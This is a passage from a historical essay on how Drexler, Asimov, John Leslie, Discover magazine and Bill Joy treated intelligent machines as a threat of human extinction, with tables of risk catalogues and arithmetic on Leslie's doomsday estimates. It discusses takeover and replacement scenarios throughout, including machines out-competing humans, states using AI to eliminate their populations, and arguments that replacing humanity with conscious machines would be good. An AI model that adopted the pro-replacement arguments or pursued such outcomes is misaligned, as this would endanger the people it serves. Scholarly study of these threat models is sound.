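Drexler then argued that AI systems working together as people do could out-think whole societies as well as individuals. Since knowledge and power each help their owner gain more of the other, advanced systems might accumulate enough of both to displace us, depending on their natures and goals. This is machine replacement by competition. Unlike Moravec, Drexler refused to regard it as progress because, as with grey goo, winning would show only that the machines were good at competing. He concluded that people must find ways to make thinking machines into law-abiding citizens.

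The phrase "depending on their natures and goals" is important because a thinking machine able to take power from people would also need a reason to do so. Grey goo would need no intentions, since a replicator that can eat the living world will do so simply by working. Drexler gave a good account of how machines might be able to displace humanity, but he hardly discussed why they would and did not say where such a reason would come from.

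Drexler's argument about governments relies on human motives. He noted that military agencies were already paying for research in AI and molecular technology, and that a state could use AI systems to design weapons, plan campaigns and fight. It could also use them on its own population. Unlike nuclear weapons, tiny spying devices and tireless artificial analysts would be very useful to a police force.

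Drexler argued that even the most cruel states had so far needed their people, because human labour is the foundation of state power. Mass killing had also been expensive and hard to organise. Totalitarian governments in the twentieth century killed millions of their citizens despite both obstacles. Advanced machines would remove these obstacles by doing the work and making the killing easy, so a government that saw its people as a nuisance could get rid of them. Vinge borrowed this remark in 1993.

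The argument requires only that machines be good enough to replace workers, soldiers and policemen. They need not have wishes of their own, or even be much cleverer than people. For that reason it is probably the strongest argument about machines in the chapter, but it is incomplete as an argument about extinction. A state that eliminates its people still has human rulers, who presumably have families and friends. The human race would end only if the rulers later lost control of their machines, or if rival states destroyed one another.

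Drexler did not recommend stopping the research. Foresight International's review of *Engines of Creation* summarises his reasoning that competition and the hope of benefits drive technology forward, that nobody can slow it down, and that a fatal mistake becomes more likely as the pace quickens, so society has to get better at looking ahead. Drexler wanted democracies to reach the breakthroughs before any oppressive state did. He and Asimov both relied on foresight, but Asimov assumed that the builders of robots would have enough of it.

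### How grey goo eclipsed the passage on AI

Drexler discussed the dangers of replicators and thinking machines together, but most readers remembered only the replicators. Mark Frauenfelder's short notice of the book lists nanotechnology's dangers as plagues, robots that lobotomise people and grey goo, but does not mention machines that out-think humanity. It also says the goo would consume everything in the universe, whereas Drexler had described a threat only to life on Earth. Simson Garfinkel's *Nanotechnology Critique* (1990) was sceptical of the whole movement, and described an early study group that had discussed what would happen if nanorobots got out of control. Freitas and Merkle's *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004) still called runaway replicators perhaps the earliest-recognised and best-known danger of nanotechnology, and cited Drexler as the first to warn of it.

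The book's subject must have helped draw attention to grey goo rather than AI. People read it to find out about nanotechnology, and reviewers naturally looked for a danger specific to that technology. Grey goo also had a memorable name and an image that a reviewer could convey in a sentence, while the threat from AI had no name and depended on goals that Drexler had left open. Length can't explain the difference, because both passages are only a few paragraphs long.

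Critics of nanotechnology also kept attention on the assembler. Between 2001 and 2003 Drexler argued in public with the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley, who held that assemblers were physically impossible and that talk of them was frightening people. In 2004 Drexler said he wished he had never used the term "gray goo". By then extinction catalogues, including Leslie's, listed nanotechnology as a separate risk, and Bostrom had ranked its deliberate misuse first.

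### Two authors and wider opinion

The two books show that the idea of machines replacing humanity was available to general readers by 1979, and that major American publishers were willing to print it. They are poor evidence of how many people believed it, because neither author was typical. Asimov had been writing stories about robots for some forty years, so he would probably have included computers in any survey he wrote. Drexler knew people who worked on artificial intelligence. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of the field, wrote the foreword to Drexler's *Engines of Creation* and later supervised his doctorate. An engineer without such contacts might have written the same book about assemblers but left out artificial intelligence.

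The topics reviewers left out are some evidence about their readers. Kirkus Reviews mentioned black holes, recombinant DNA and the heat death of the universe in a single paragraph on Asimov, but not computers. The description on Asimov Reviews' page for *A Choice of Catastrophes* lists technology, nuclear warfare and pollution as the most imminent dangers, but "technology" could mean almost anything. Drexler's book had British editions in 1990 and 1996 and appeared in Japanese, Spanish and Russian by 2000, but people who bought it for the assemblers may have skipped or disbelieved the few paragraphs on AI.

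A single book may not capture all of its author's opinions. The Israeli science site Hayadan discusses two articles in which Asimov compared the computer with the human brain and reached opposite conclusions. In one, "Our Intelligent Servants", he predicted that computers would become as intelligent as humans.

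## Computers in John Leslie's The End of the World, 1996

John Leslie was a philosopher of cosmology at the University of Guelph in Ontario. According to a short Lifeboat Foundation profile, *John Leslie, M.Litt. (Oxford), F.R.S.C*, his book *Value and Existence* (1979) argued for the Platonic idea that the universe may exist simply because it is good that it should. That work led him to ask why the universe seems so well suited to intelligent life, then to the doomsday argument, and then to *The End of the World*. He mostly reported what other people expected of machines. He added his own estimate of the risk of extinction from all causes together, and a doubt about whether a world inherited by computers would be worth having.

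### Where computers come in the list

The headings that Ronald Bracewell copied out for Times Higher Education fall into four groups.

| Group | Entries, in Leslie's order |
|---|---|
| Risks already well recognised | Nuclear war; biological warfare; chemical warfare; destruction of the ozone layer; greenhouse effect; poisoning by pollution; disease |
| Risks often unrecognised: natural disasters | Volcanic eruptions; asteroids and comets; an extreme ice age caused by an interstellar cloud; a nearby supernova; other massive astronomical explosions; unpredictable breakdown of a complex system; something unknown |
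| Risks often unrecognised: man-made disasters | Unwillingness to rear children; genetic engineering; nanotechnology; computers; some other technology that had become crucial to survival, perhaps just agriculture; a new big bang in the laboratory; an all-destroying phase transition; annihilation by extraterrestrials; something unknown |
| Risks from philosophy | Threats associated with religions; Schopenhauerian pessimism; negative utilitarianism; the prisoner's dilemma |

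The "phase transition" is the vacuum disaster. Computers are the fourth of the nine man-made disasters, after genetic engineering and nanotechnology and before the physics experiments. Leslie thought that people often failed to recognise the danger from computers, though they already knew about nuclear war and the greenhouse effect. Prospect's *lock up your laptops* makes a similar complaint, that hardly anyone had rigorously discussed whether artificial intelligence might replace human beings.

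The order of the entries does not seem to be a ranking. Leslie listed unwillingness to rear children first among the man-made risks, before any that involve machines or laboratories. In a review of the book titled *The Long View*, Reilly (1998) reports that Leslie worried about this because the human race would die out by 2400 if its birth rate matched Germany's. Reilly found the book valuable but "a bit of a mess", and complained that Leslie piled up the scenarios without much attention to order or plausibility.

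Leslie listed risks from philosophy as well as from natural events such as supernovas, and one of the computer dangers depends on the philosophical risks. Negative utilitarianism holds that morality requires only the reduction of suffering. Since any population will include some unhappy people, the view seems to recommend having no people at all. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, although both would do better by cooperating. Leslie gave the last chapter of the book to this dilemma and nuclear revenge. These ideas could do harm indirectly, by making people less willing to prevent a disaster or even willing to cause one. People who deliberately handed the world over to machines would be acting on an idea of this sort.

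Beard and Torres call Leslie's way of sorting dangers the "etiological approach". It separates risks by primary cause, so that one can trace the steps from cause to catastrophe and look for a place to interrupt them. This works well for asteroids but badly for computers, because a computer fault that starts a nuclear war belongs under nuclear war as much as under computers. The collapse of a computer network on which everyone depends is also much like the danger under Leslie's next heading, the failure of some other technology that had become crucial to survival. Of the dangers he discussed, only the replacement of humans by machines belongs solely under computers.

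### Nuclear weapons and information systems

Leslie briefly described the dangers of computers in *The end is nigh*, an essay published in February 1996, a month before the book. He began with nuclear weapons, which he said computers control "to a degree kept secret from us". To estimate the chance of an accidental launch, an outsider would have to know how many human decisions stand between a warning and the firing of a missile, and governments did not publish that. He thought the danger of accidental war might be higher than ever, because the Soviet Union had collapsed but its bombs remained.

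Leslie supported this worry with a good deal of evidence. John Allemang, who reviewed the book for the Canadian magazine *Quill and Quire*, described its information about false alarms in military detection systems as detailed and up to date. No other computer danger had a record of actual incidents behind it. People caught the machines' mistakes and none of the alarms led to a launch, but it is hard to say how much longer luck or judgement would have prevented one.

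If a computer started a nuclear war, whether anyone survived would depend on the number of weapons, the fires and the climate afterwards, which would all be the same if a general had started the war on purpose. So the argument that computers could cause extinction in this way is only as strong as the argument that nuclear war could.

Leslie's second worry was that the increasingly important information systems governed by computers might break down catastrophically. The essay gives no example, but Smith (1998) mentions in *John Leslie, The End Of The World*, a critical notice of the book, that Leslie later answered one criticism by citing press forecasts about the millennium bug. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year, and engineers feared that they would mistake 2000 for 1900. The most extreme forecasts were that 45,000 mainframe computers would crash and paralyse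 whole societies. An American study put the cost of prevention at around $600 billion. The US Defense Department had warned that the country might be unable to respond to military threats and that some weapon systems could run out of control.

January 2000 brought scattered faults and no general collapse, but this doesn't show that the forecasts were foolish, since governments and companies had spent several years repairing their programs. The example is a weak one for extinction because a society paralysed by its computers would still contain people, and many people in 1996 lived by farming without computers. A breakdown could end the species only if everyone depended on the machines so completely that nobody could go back to living without them. Leslie's entry makes better sense as a warning about a later, more automated world, where the breakdown would still have to be general and permanent.

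In the London Review of Books, Mark Greenberg distinguished Leslie from people whose fears came from the year-2000 computer problem, because Leslie's message came from the doomsday argument.

### What Leslie meant by "the main threat"

Leslie wrote in the essay that full-sized computers "pose the main threat in the near future". On its own, this could misleadingly suggest that he ranked them above nuclear war and pollution.

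The sentence follows a passage on nanotechnology, in which Leslie mentions the miniature computers that would control grey goo and says that such a calamity is probably another two or three centuries away. He then turns to full-sized computers, which were the nearer danger because they already existed.

Leslie used strong language about other dangers in the same essay. He wrote that biological warfare had become "very threatening", that the loss of the ozone layer "could really be disastrous", and that greenhouse warming "could also be fatal". His sentence about computers shows that he took them seriously as a present danger, but he did not compare them with these other dangers, so it does not show that he ranked them first. In 2002 he named biological warfare as the most likely cause of extinction.

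Leslie regarded computers as one of the less fanciful dangers. He introduced the physics disasters as "more exotic dangers", then turned to what he considered less bizarre ones: genetic engineering, nanotechnology and computers. He also placed the danger from computers earlier. Some physicists thought that accelerators might reach the energies needed for a vacuum disaster during the next two centuries, while people working on artificial intelligence often expected computers to overtake humans during the coming century.

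These differences in timing had little effect on his estimate of the total risk, because he estimated the chance of extinction within five centuries. Grey goo in 2250 would count towards that figure just as much as a nuclear war in 1997. But the timing would matter a great deal to a government deciding what to do first.

### The replacement of everyone

Leslie's third danger was that machines would replace humans, a prospect that several researchers in artificial intelligence welcomed. Leslie mentioned an expert who was already working towards it, and added that "the computers might soon be working towards it themselves".

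The essay names neither Moravec nor Vinge, but the views Leslie reported are much closer to Moravec's. In *Mind Children*, Moravec cheerfully predicted that "within the next century" machines would become as complex as ourselves, and that they would eventually go beyond everything we know. The researchers Leslie described had the same loose timetable and the same attitude. Moravec could also have been the expert working towards replacement, since he built robots and regarded them as humanity's offspring, but Leslie's description would fit anyone in the field with similar ambitions.

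Leslie used none of the distinctive ideas in Vinge's essay. He gave no date earlier than "the coming century" and did not mention runaway improvement or escape from confinement, so there is no reason to credit Vinge with any part of the entry.

The danger in Vinge's account is that people lose control of a technology they could not have resisted building, whereas in most of Leslie's short passage people bring about the replacement because they believe it would be an improvement. Only his last sentence, on computers that work towards the replacement themselves, describes machines with aims of their own. He did not explain how they would acquire this aim or carry it out, and neither had Drexler ten years earlier. The passage does not describe a robot revolt or a machine that destroys people in pursuit of a badly chosen goal.

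Leslie continued to list machine replacement after the book. The summary of his 1999 report, *Risking human extinction*, includes "computers replacing humans entirely, as some people think would be desirable". This is the only computer danger in the summary, although the millennium bug was then in the news. Leslie may still have worried about missile computers and information systems, since the summary covers a dozen threats in one sentence and could not include everything.

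### Whether the machines would have lives worth living

Leslie suspected that "bad philosophy" lay behind the researchers' hopes, because it was far from clear that computers, however smart, would ever be truly conscious and therefore have lives worth living.

The researchers thought replacement would be good because computers could be happier, longer-lived and smarter than we are. Leslie reasons that these advantages have value only if computers are conscious. Happiness has to be felt by someone, a long life is good for the one living it only if there is something it is like to live it, and intelligence without experience benefits nobody in itself. If computers are not conscious, a planet full of intelligent machines would therefore contain no more value than an empty one.

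The objection concerns whether replacement would be good, not whether it would happen. Prospect pointed out that people sometimes confuse these questions, assuming that computers cannot reproduce human consciousness and wrongly concluding that they cannot replace humans. Leslie kept the questions separate, listing replacement as a danger even though he doubted that the machines would be conscious.

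Moravec could reply to this, since he believed that machines already had the beginnings of awareness, which would develop into a consciousness comparable to ours. This belief rested on the conviction that a brain is itself a machine. *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, in The New Atlantis, describes the reasoning of people who expect machines to replace us. They hold that the brain is an electro-chemical machine with a great but finite number of connections, that it obeys the laws of physics, and that we call its product mind or consciousness. If that is right, at least one kind of machine is conscious, and there is no obvious reason why only machines made of living cells should be.

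Moravec had defended this view since high school, when a fellow student claimed that no machine could ever be truly human. He proposed replacing a person's neurons one at a time with artificial parts that did the same job, and asked at what point the humanness would disappear. The person's behaviour would not change at any step. It seems absurd that replacing a single cell could end a person's consciousness, so the fully artificial brain should be as conscious as the original.

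This is a good argument, but it has two weaknesses. Consciousness might fade gradually as the parts are replaced, so no single step would be decisive and the result could still be an unconscious machine that insisted it was conscious. The argument also covers only machines that copy the organisation of a brain. Moravec expected his robots to descend from programs that steer vehicles and run companies, and a mind built that way might have very little in common with ours. The Los Angeles Times article *Are Computers on a Pathway to Replace the Human Species?* (1999) observes that Moravec and two other authors took a near-total likeness between brains and computers for granted. Leslie only had to show that this likeness was in doubt.

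For Leslie, doubt about whether the machines would be conscious is reason enough not to replace humanity with them, because replacement would be irreversible. Suppose there is an even chance that they would be conscious, and that if so their lives would be three times as good as ours. Replacement would then have an expected gain of 50 per cent. But people could also wait until they understood consciousness better, and replace themselves later if they found that the machines would be conscious. Waiting a century would lose little compared with a future of millions of years, and it would avoid an even chance of losing everything. Moravec's best answer would be that competition or a natural disaster might make waiting impossible.

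### A difficulty for Leslie's own ethics

Consciousness mattered more to Leslie than to many other philosophers, because his own ethics would have given him little other reason to object to computers replacing humans. In the essay, he attacked theories that treat morality as only a way to reduce conflicts between people who already exist. On such theories, people who would never be born if we lost the ozone layer have no right to be born, so their absence wrongs nobody. He called these doctrines yet another threat to our survival, "assuming that anyone listened to philosophers".

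Reilly described Leslie's position as broadly utilitarian and thought his treatment of the ethics of survival the best part of the book. Leslie criticised John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*, arguing that a morality based on fairness requires us to treat people equally but gives us no particular reason to increase total well-being or to prefer a large population to none.

Concern for future well-being is a good reason to keep the human race going, but it is also a good reason to replace it with machines, if they could be conscious and much happier than people. Shiller drew this conclusion about two decades later in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, which argues that we have a strong moral reason to give future generations a significantly better world when this requires comparatively little sacrifice from us. The paper concludes that if we could create artificial beings with whatever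 physical and psychological traits we chose, we should engineer our own extinction so that the planet's resources could go to creatures with better lives.

Leslie's doubt applies directly to Shiller's assumption. To choose a machine's psychological traits, an engineer would have to know how to make it conscious and how to check that it was. The case for replacement depends on that knowledge. If engineers had it, Leslie would have needed a different objection, perhaps that we owe something to the people now alive or that human life has a value which happier machines would not replace. On his own principles, therefore, his doubt about consciousness is the main reason for counting a peaceful and voluntary replacement as a disaster.

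Whether machines were conscious also affected what counted as doom. When Reilly summarised the long future that Leslie hoped for, in which our descendants colonise the galaxy, he included "conscious entities of its devising" alongside the human species. On that reading, machines that replaced us would belong to the hopeful future if they were conscious and to the extinction Leslie feared if they were not, although humans would be extinct in the strict sense either way.

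### Five, thirty and forty per cent

Leslie published different totals within a few weeks of each other.

| Where the figure appears | Risk before the doomsday argument | Risk after it |
|---|---|---|
| *The end is nigh*, February 1996 | 5 per cent | 40 per cent |
| *The End of the World*, March 1996 | none stated with the total | 30 per cent |
| Leslie's private explanation to Smith, printed in 1998 | 5 per cent | 30 per cent |

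Leslie's estimates of the risk of human extinction refer to the next five centuries. In the book, he wrote that the chance of avoiding extinction was "encouragingly high, perhaps as high as 70 per cent", which leaves a risk of at least 30 per cent. Bracewell quoted the sentence with relief after reading so many gloomy assessments. Leslie's tone had been almost the opposite in the essay, where he gave the human race "little more than a half chance". Both estimates were guesses, and they are close enough that the difference probably means little. *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) used the book's figure, reporting Leslie's estimate as a 30 per cent risk.

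One can work out how strong a doomsday argument Leslie was using by comparing the odds before and after. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. A 5 per cent risk has odds of 0.05 to 0.95, and a 40 per cent risk has odds of 0.40 to 0.60. The increase is therefore

$$\frac{0.40/0.60}{0.05/0.95}=\frac{0.667}{0.0526}\approx 13.$$

The book's 30 per cent implies a smaller factor of about 8.

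Both factors are tiny compared with what the argument would give at full strength. In the essay, Leslie estimated that about one in ten humans born so far was still alive. If the race died out soon, about a tenth of everyone who ever lived would have been alive at the same time as us. If it lasted for many more centuries or spread through the galaxy, the proportion might be only one in 10,000, or less than one in ten million. Even the less extreme comparison gives a factor of 1,000, which would raise a 5 per cent risk to 98 per cent, but Leslie stopped at 40 per cent.

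Leslie reduced the effect because he thought the future was probably not yet fixed. Smith says in a note, based on what Leslie told him privately, that the figure was no higher than 30 per cent because the universe might be indeterministic to a significant extent, meaning that its present state does not settle what will happen next.

An example of Leslie's that Reilly repeated helps to show why this matters. You have entered a lottery and think it 98 per cent likely that 1,000 people entered and 2 per cent likely that only ten did. Your name comes out among the first three. That had a chance of three in ten if there were ten names in the urn, but only three in 1,000 if there were 1,000. The probability of the small lottery rises to

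$$\frac{0.02\times 0.3}{0.02\times 0.3+0.98\times 0.003}\approx 0.67.$$

The names were all in the urn before the draw, so an early draw is evidence about how many there were. If the organisers instead put in ten names, drew three, and only then rolled dice to decide whether to add another 990, your early draw would be no evidence of how the dice would fall. If the number of future humans likewise depends on events that are not yet determined, our place in history is much weaker evidence about that number.

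An open future weakens the argument without destroying it, provided that part of the outcome is already settled. One could reproduce Leslie's figures roughly by averaging. Someone who thought it 38 per cent likely that the full argument applied, and otherwise kept to a 5 per cent risk, would arrive at

$$0.38\times 98+0.62\times 5\approx 40\ \text{per cent}.$$

A total of 30 per cent would require a chance of about 27 per cent that the full argument applied. This calculation is only an illustration, because the essay gives no formula for the reduction. But it shows that Leslie's totals depended at least as much on his opinion about determinism as on what he had found out about weapons, pollution or computers.

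The reduction should not affect every danger equally. If chemicals already in the air were going to destroy the ozone layer, that outcome would already be partly settled. Replacement by machines depended on inventions and decisions that nobody had made in 1996. By Leslie's own reasoning, the doomsday argument should raise this risk less than it raises the risk from damage already under way. He applied the reduction to the total risk, so he did not have to work out its effect on the risk from computers.

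### Bracewell's complaint about method

In the essay, Leslie said that his figure of 5 per cent was "not pulled out of thin air", and then described the dangers behind it. He did not reach the figure by adding up the dangers on his list, and he gave no odds for any of them, so it is impossible to say how much of the 5 per cent came from computers.

After a long discussion of risk assessment and Bayesian probability, Leslie declined to combine the separate probabilities, on the grounds that the total risk "cannot possibly exceed 100 per cent". Bracewell thought this was a failure of method, and replied that actuaries routinely combine such probabilities and can work out a life expectancy from the result.

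Leslie's reason for not combining the risks is a poor one. Probabilities can exceed 100 per cent only if one adds them, and adding is the wrong operation. To combine independent dangers, one multiplies the chances of surviving each:

$$P(\text{survival})=(1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_n).$$

If ten independent dangers each carry a 20 per cent risk, the chance of surviving all of them is $0.8^{10}$, or about 11 per cent, so the combined risk is about 89 per cent. Risks combined this way can never exceed 100 per cent, however many are included, whereas adding these ten would give 200 per cent.

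Dividing the total risk among the dangers would have exposed a tension in the book. Leslie listed 23 natural and man-made dangers, leaving aside the risks from philosophy. If they shared a total risk of 5 per cent equally, each would have only about a 0.2 per cent chance of ending the species within 500 years. Yet the book gave Bracewell the impression that the risk was high in case after case. Either most of those cases were very unlikely to end the species, or the 5 per cent was too low.

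Bracewell's method also makes the totals easier to grasp. If the danger were the same every year, Leslie's figures would correspond to the following.

| Risk over 500 years | Risk in any one year | Life expectancy of the human race |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 1 in 9,700 | 9,700 years |
| 30 per cent | 1 in 1,400 | 1,400 years |
| 40 per cent | 1 in 980 | 980 years |

Leslie had better reasons for caution than the one he gave. Actuaries rely on records of millions of deaths, but no such record exists for human extinction. A combined figure would have looked more exact than the guesses behind it. Reilly noticed that the doomsday argument has the same problem, since it magnifies risks that nobody can quantify. The guesses may also have been biased upward, since Bostrom suggested that people who think the threats are severe are more likely to write books about them.

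The dangers on the list are not independent either, since a computer fault could start a nuclear war. Suppose that nuclear war has a 1 per cent chance of ending the human race, and that a computer fault would have started the war in half of those cases. Someone who counted 1 per cent under nuclear war and another 0.5 per cent under computers would count the same 0.5 per cent twice. Leslie would have had to decide which heading to put such accidents under before multiplying any probabilities.

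A constant yearly risk also describes machine replacement poorly. The chance that computers would replace everyone in 1997 was practically nil. It would rise as machines approached human ability, and might fall again if people learned to control them or decided not to build them. To estimate the risk for each year, Leslie would have needed to say when such machines were likely to appear, how quickly they would improve, and how likely people were to let them take over. Moravec and Vinge had both published dates for the machines' arrival. Because Leslie estimated the total risk by judgement, he needed only to say that experts often expected such machines during the coming century.

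## A magazine list and a public warning: Discover and Bill Joy in 2000

In 2000 two American magazines published articles for general readers on how humanity might end. *Wired*, a monthly about digital culture, ran a long warning by the computer engineer Bill Joy in April. In October the popular science magazine *Discover* printed a list of twenty ways the world could end. Both articles drew largely on Moravec for their account of intelligent machines. *Discover* introduced robots as a tired idea, while Joy considered them as serious a threat as engineered plagues.

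### Twenty dooms in four groups

Powell (2000), in *20 Ways the World Could End*, sorted the dangers as follows.

| Group | Entries |
|---|---|
| Natural disasters | 1 Asteroid impact; 2 gamma-ray burst; 3 collapse of the vacuum; 4 rogue black holes; 5 giant solar flares; 6 reversal of Earth's magnetic field; 7 flood-basalt volcanism; 8 global epidemics |
| Human-triggered disasters | 9 Global warming; 10 ecosystem collapse; 11 biotech disaster; 12 particle accelerator mishap; 13 nanotechnology disaster; 14 environmental toxins |
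| Willful self-destruction | 15 Global war; 16 robots take over; 17 mass insanity |
| A greater force is directed against us | 18 Alien invasion; 19 divine intervention; 20 someone wakes up and realises it was all a dream |

Powell numbered the items without ranking them and gave no odds. He also used "the world could end" loosely. For example, he thought humans would probably survive an asteroid a little over half a mile wide, though civilisation might not. The list marked *Discover*'s twentieth anniversary, which probably explains its length, since *30 Ways the World Could End* (Powell 2010) added ten more items for the thirtieth.

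Powell opened with the doomsday argument. If humans spread through the galaxy, trillions of people may eventually live, and we are unlikely to be among the first hundredth of a per cent of them. (With about 60 billion births so far, that fraction implies a total of about 600 trillion.) Conversely, he wrote, about a fifth of all the people who had ever lived were alive in 2000, so unusually many people would witness a doomsday now, and now is "not such an improbable time". Leslie had put the share at one in ten, which fits six billion living people and 60 billion births much better.

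Powell's second version makes an early end less surprising, but it doesn't raise the risk unless one also compares an early end with a long future, as Leslie did. Powell didn't apply the argument to any estimate of risk, and used it only in the first paragraph of the *Discover* article, to introduce the subject.

### "Robots take over", sentence by sentence

Entry 16 begins, "People create smart robots, which turn against us and take over the world." The next sentence is "Yawn." Powell then says that films, television and comic books have shown this for decades, and that there are still no smart robots.

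Powell did not treat fiction as a reason to doubt the other dangers. He also began the asteroid entry by admitting that "the cheesy Hollywood treatment" makes a disaster hard to take seriously, but he then presented evidence, including the 1908 explosion over Siberia. He expected self-replicating nanomachines within a few decades, although they, like smart robots, did not yet exist. He offered no evidence or mechanism for the robot revolt.

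Powell came closer to explaining how AI could cause extinction in his entry on aliens, though he did not make the connection. He suggested that aliens might want the hydrogen in the oceans and swat us aside as loggers might dismiss the insects of a rainforest. A machine pursuing its own project could do the same without any hostility, which is roughly how a badly programmed superintelligence would kill people.

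In the fifth sentence, which starts with "Yet", Moravec "remains a believer". In the sixth, machines match human intelligence by 2040, and perhaps human consciousness, and in the seventh they improve further. In the eighth, people and machines live in symbiosis and eventually merge into "postbiologicals" with vastly greater intellectual power. The entry shifts from robot revolt to machine replacement and never returns to the possibility that the machines might turn against people.

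This is a milder version of Moravec's view. He hoped that people could join the machines but did not expect those who stayed behind to last. The introduction to Platt's profile of him in *Wired* gave the same date, 2040, and added that the robots would then "displace us as the dominant form of life on Earth".

The ninth sentence cites Marvin Minsky, who expected much the same. In Powell's paraphrase, people will move their minds into "computer-enhanced mechanical surrogates" and have almost unlimited files of information and experience to consult. Minsky (1994) had given his reasons in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, arguing that a copy of a brain need only reproduce what each part does for the other parts, not every detail. If the brain had a trillion components, a million tiny construction machines, each making a thousand parts a second, could build the copy in about 17 minutes.

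Minsky also thought that people remember surprisingly little. Experiments suggested that nobody learns more than about two bits a second for long. At that rate, someone who learned for twelve hours a day for a century would take in about three billion bits, less than a compact disc holds, so better storage would be a great improvement. He answered the question in his title with "Yes, but they will be our children", and saw little sense in dividing the future into "us" and "them".

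In the tenth sentence, Powell leaves open whether this would be the end of humanity or the next stage in evolution, which "depends on your point of view". If everyone merged, the human species would be extinct in the strict sense, but someone who believes an upload is still the same person would say nobody had died. Opinions had differed widely when Minsky presented his ideas. At least three-quarters of the people in several audiences seemed to think human lives were already long enough, while his scientist friends wanted centuries more.

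The last five sentences turn to virtual reality. Powell wrote that Minsky's vision "might sound vaguely familiar", and recalled how journalists greeted the first virtual-reality machines, around 1989, as "electronic LSD" that might never let the user out. In his account, sociologists worried that our culture or even our species would wither away, but then people tried the machines, found the experience like playing Pac-Man with a bowling ball taped to the head, and stopped talking about it. He ended by crediting Minsky with recognising that the merger is "quite a few years away".

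A clumsy headset is poor evidence about whether anyone could copy a brain, though the comparison makes uploading look like another passing craze. The older fear also persisted. Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia* (2000) reports on a conference held that same October, at which the novelist Arthur C. Clarke predicted in a taped interview that virtual reality would become so attractive that people would stop making an effort, which "could well be the end of the human race".

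### Why robots came under wilful self-destruction

Powell put the robots between global war and mass insanity. A revolt would be an accident from the makers' point of view, so it would fit better among the human-triggered disasters, next to escaped nanomachines. The word "willful" in the heading suits the second half of the entry, where people choose to merge with machines. But under the heading, that choice also counts as destruction, and Powell left open in the text whether it is. The placement shouldn't be given much weight, since people don't choose mass insanity either, and he may just have needed somewhere to put the entry.

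Ten years later, in the sequel, he treated a robot takeover and merging with machines as separate dangers. He still rated the odds of a takeover "indeterminate", because the technology had made "only modest progress since 2000". He listed merging with machines as a new danger, "Information overload", based on the inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecast of a singularity in 2045, and rated its odds "indeterminate, but likely".

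Powell did cite Leslie in 2000, in the entry on global war, for the point that genetic engineering might permit "ethnic" biological weapons, which would mainly attack one group. None of Leslie's worries about computers appears in the list. Computer failure has no entry of its own, and the year-2000 bug appears only as "Y2K mania", under divine intervention. Powell mentions the possibility of an accidental nuclear exchange, but not the warning computers that might cause one.

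*Discover* also mentions Joy, under nanotechnology, as a pessimist who saw tiny machines as ideal tools for soldiers and terrorists. It does not say that he was just as worried about robots.

### Joy's three technologies

Joy, a cofounder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, traced his alarm to a conversation in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998. He was sitting with the philosopher John Searle when Kurzweil, who had invented the first reading machine for the blind, joined them and said that people would become robots or fuse with them. Searle objected that robots could not be conscious. Joy had always regarded such robots as science fiction, and it shook him to hear someone he respected argue that they would soon be possible.

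Joy's essay is narrower than a full catalogue of extinction risks. It leaves out natural disasters and compares three new technologies with the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons of the twentieth century.

| Technology | What Joy feared | When he expected it |
|---|---|---|
| Genetics | An engineered plague, released by accident, by an army or by terrorists | Genetic engineering was already far advanced |
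| Nanotechnology | Grey goo, or devices built to destroy selectively | Assemblers within about 20 years |
| Robotics | A robot species that displaces humans | Intelligent robots possible by 2030 |

Joy thought all three shared a danger that earlier weapons lacked, because their products could copy themselves. A bomb explodes once, he wrote, "but one bot can become many". He also expected the new technologies to be easier to obtain, since a nuclear weapon needs rare materials and closely guarded information, while knowledge alone would be enough to misuse them. Companies were developing them for profit, whereas nuclear research had been fairly contained within government laboratories.

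The essay ranks robots equally with the other technologies because Joy judged them all by self-replication. On most other measures, robots would have come last. Engineered organisms already existed and reproduced, as cells naturally do. Nobody had built an assembler, but replication was central to the idea of one. A robot, however clever, would need mines, factories and power stations before it could make another robot. Joy addressed this gap in one sentence, calling it "only a small step" from an intelligent robot to a robot species. The step might be small for machines that already ran the economy, but it would be enormous for the first intelligent robot in a laboratory, and people would have many chances to notice.

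### What Joy took from Kurzweil and Moravec

Kurzweil gave Joy part of his forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which predicted that humans would become nearly immortal by merging with machines. Joy was most troubled by a passage Kurzweil had quoted from Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs killed three people over 17 years. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous but saw some merit in his reasoning.

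Kaczynski considered two possibilities. In the first, people let machines make more and more decisions because they make them better. Eventually society becomes too complicated for humans to run, and switching the machines off "would amount to suicide". This happens without people deliberately handing over power or machines seizing it. In the second, a small elite keeps control and no longer needs anyone else's labour. It might exterminate everyone else, lower the birth rate until they died out, or keep them as something like domestic animals. The second case resembles Drexler's argument about governments, and neither requires a robot to rebel.

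Joy took an argument about competition from Moravec's *Robot*. South America was once full of marsupials. When a land bridge joined it to North America, slightly more efficient placental mammals eliminated nearly all of them within a few thousand years. Moravec thought that superior robots would do the same to people in a completely free market, by bidding up the price of matter, energy and space until humans could no longer afford to live. Taxes on the robot industries might postpone this for a long time. Joy called the scenario "a textbook dystopia" and wrote that, in Moravec's view, humans "clearly face extinction". In *Alas, mankind, we knew him …*, the journalist Andrew Smith (2001) printed almost the same words as a casual observation by Moravec himself.

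Joy worked out the date from his own knowledge of microprocessors. Until 1999 he had expected chips to stop improving in about 2010. Progress in molecular electronics, which uses single molecules as circuit elements, persuaded him that they could keep doubling in power for another thirty years. At one doubling every 18 months, that gives

$$2^{20}\approx 1{,}000{,}000.$$

Moravec's brain estimate required only a 100,000-fold improvement on the desktop computers of 1999, so the forecast allowed for his estimate to be ten times too low. But it assumed that speed was the right thing to measure. Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at MIT, disputed this in a reply excerpted in the Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, arguing that faster chips will not necessarily be smarter, "let alone lead to self-replication".

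Joy rejected the hope that Moravec and Minsky shared. He thought that a robotic existence would be so unlike a human one that the robots "would in no sense be our children", and that people who downloaded themselves might lose their humanity. Unlike Leslie's objection, which depended on doubt about whether the machines would be conscious, Joy's would apply even if they were.

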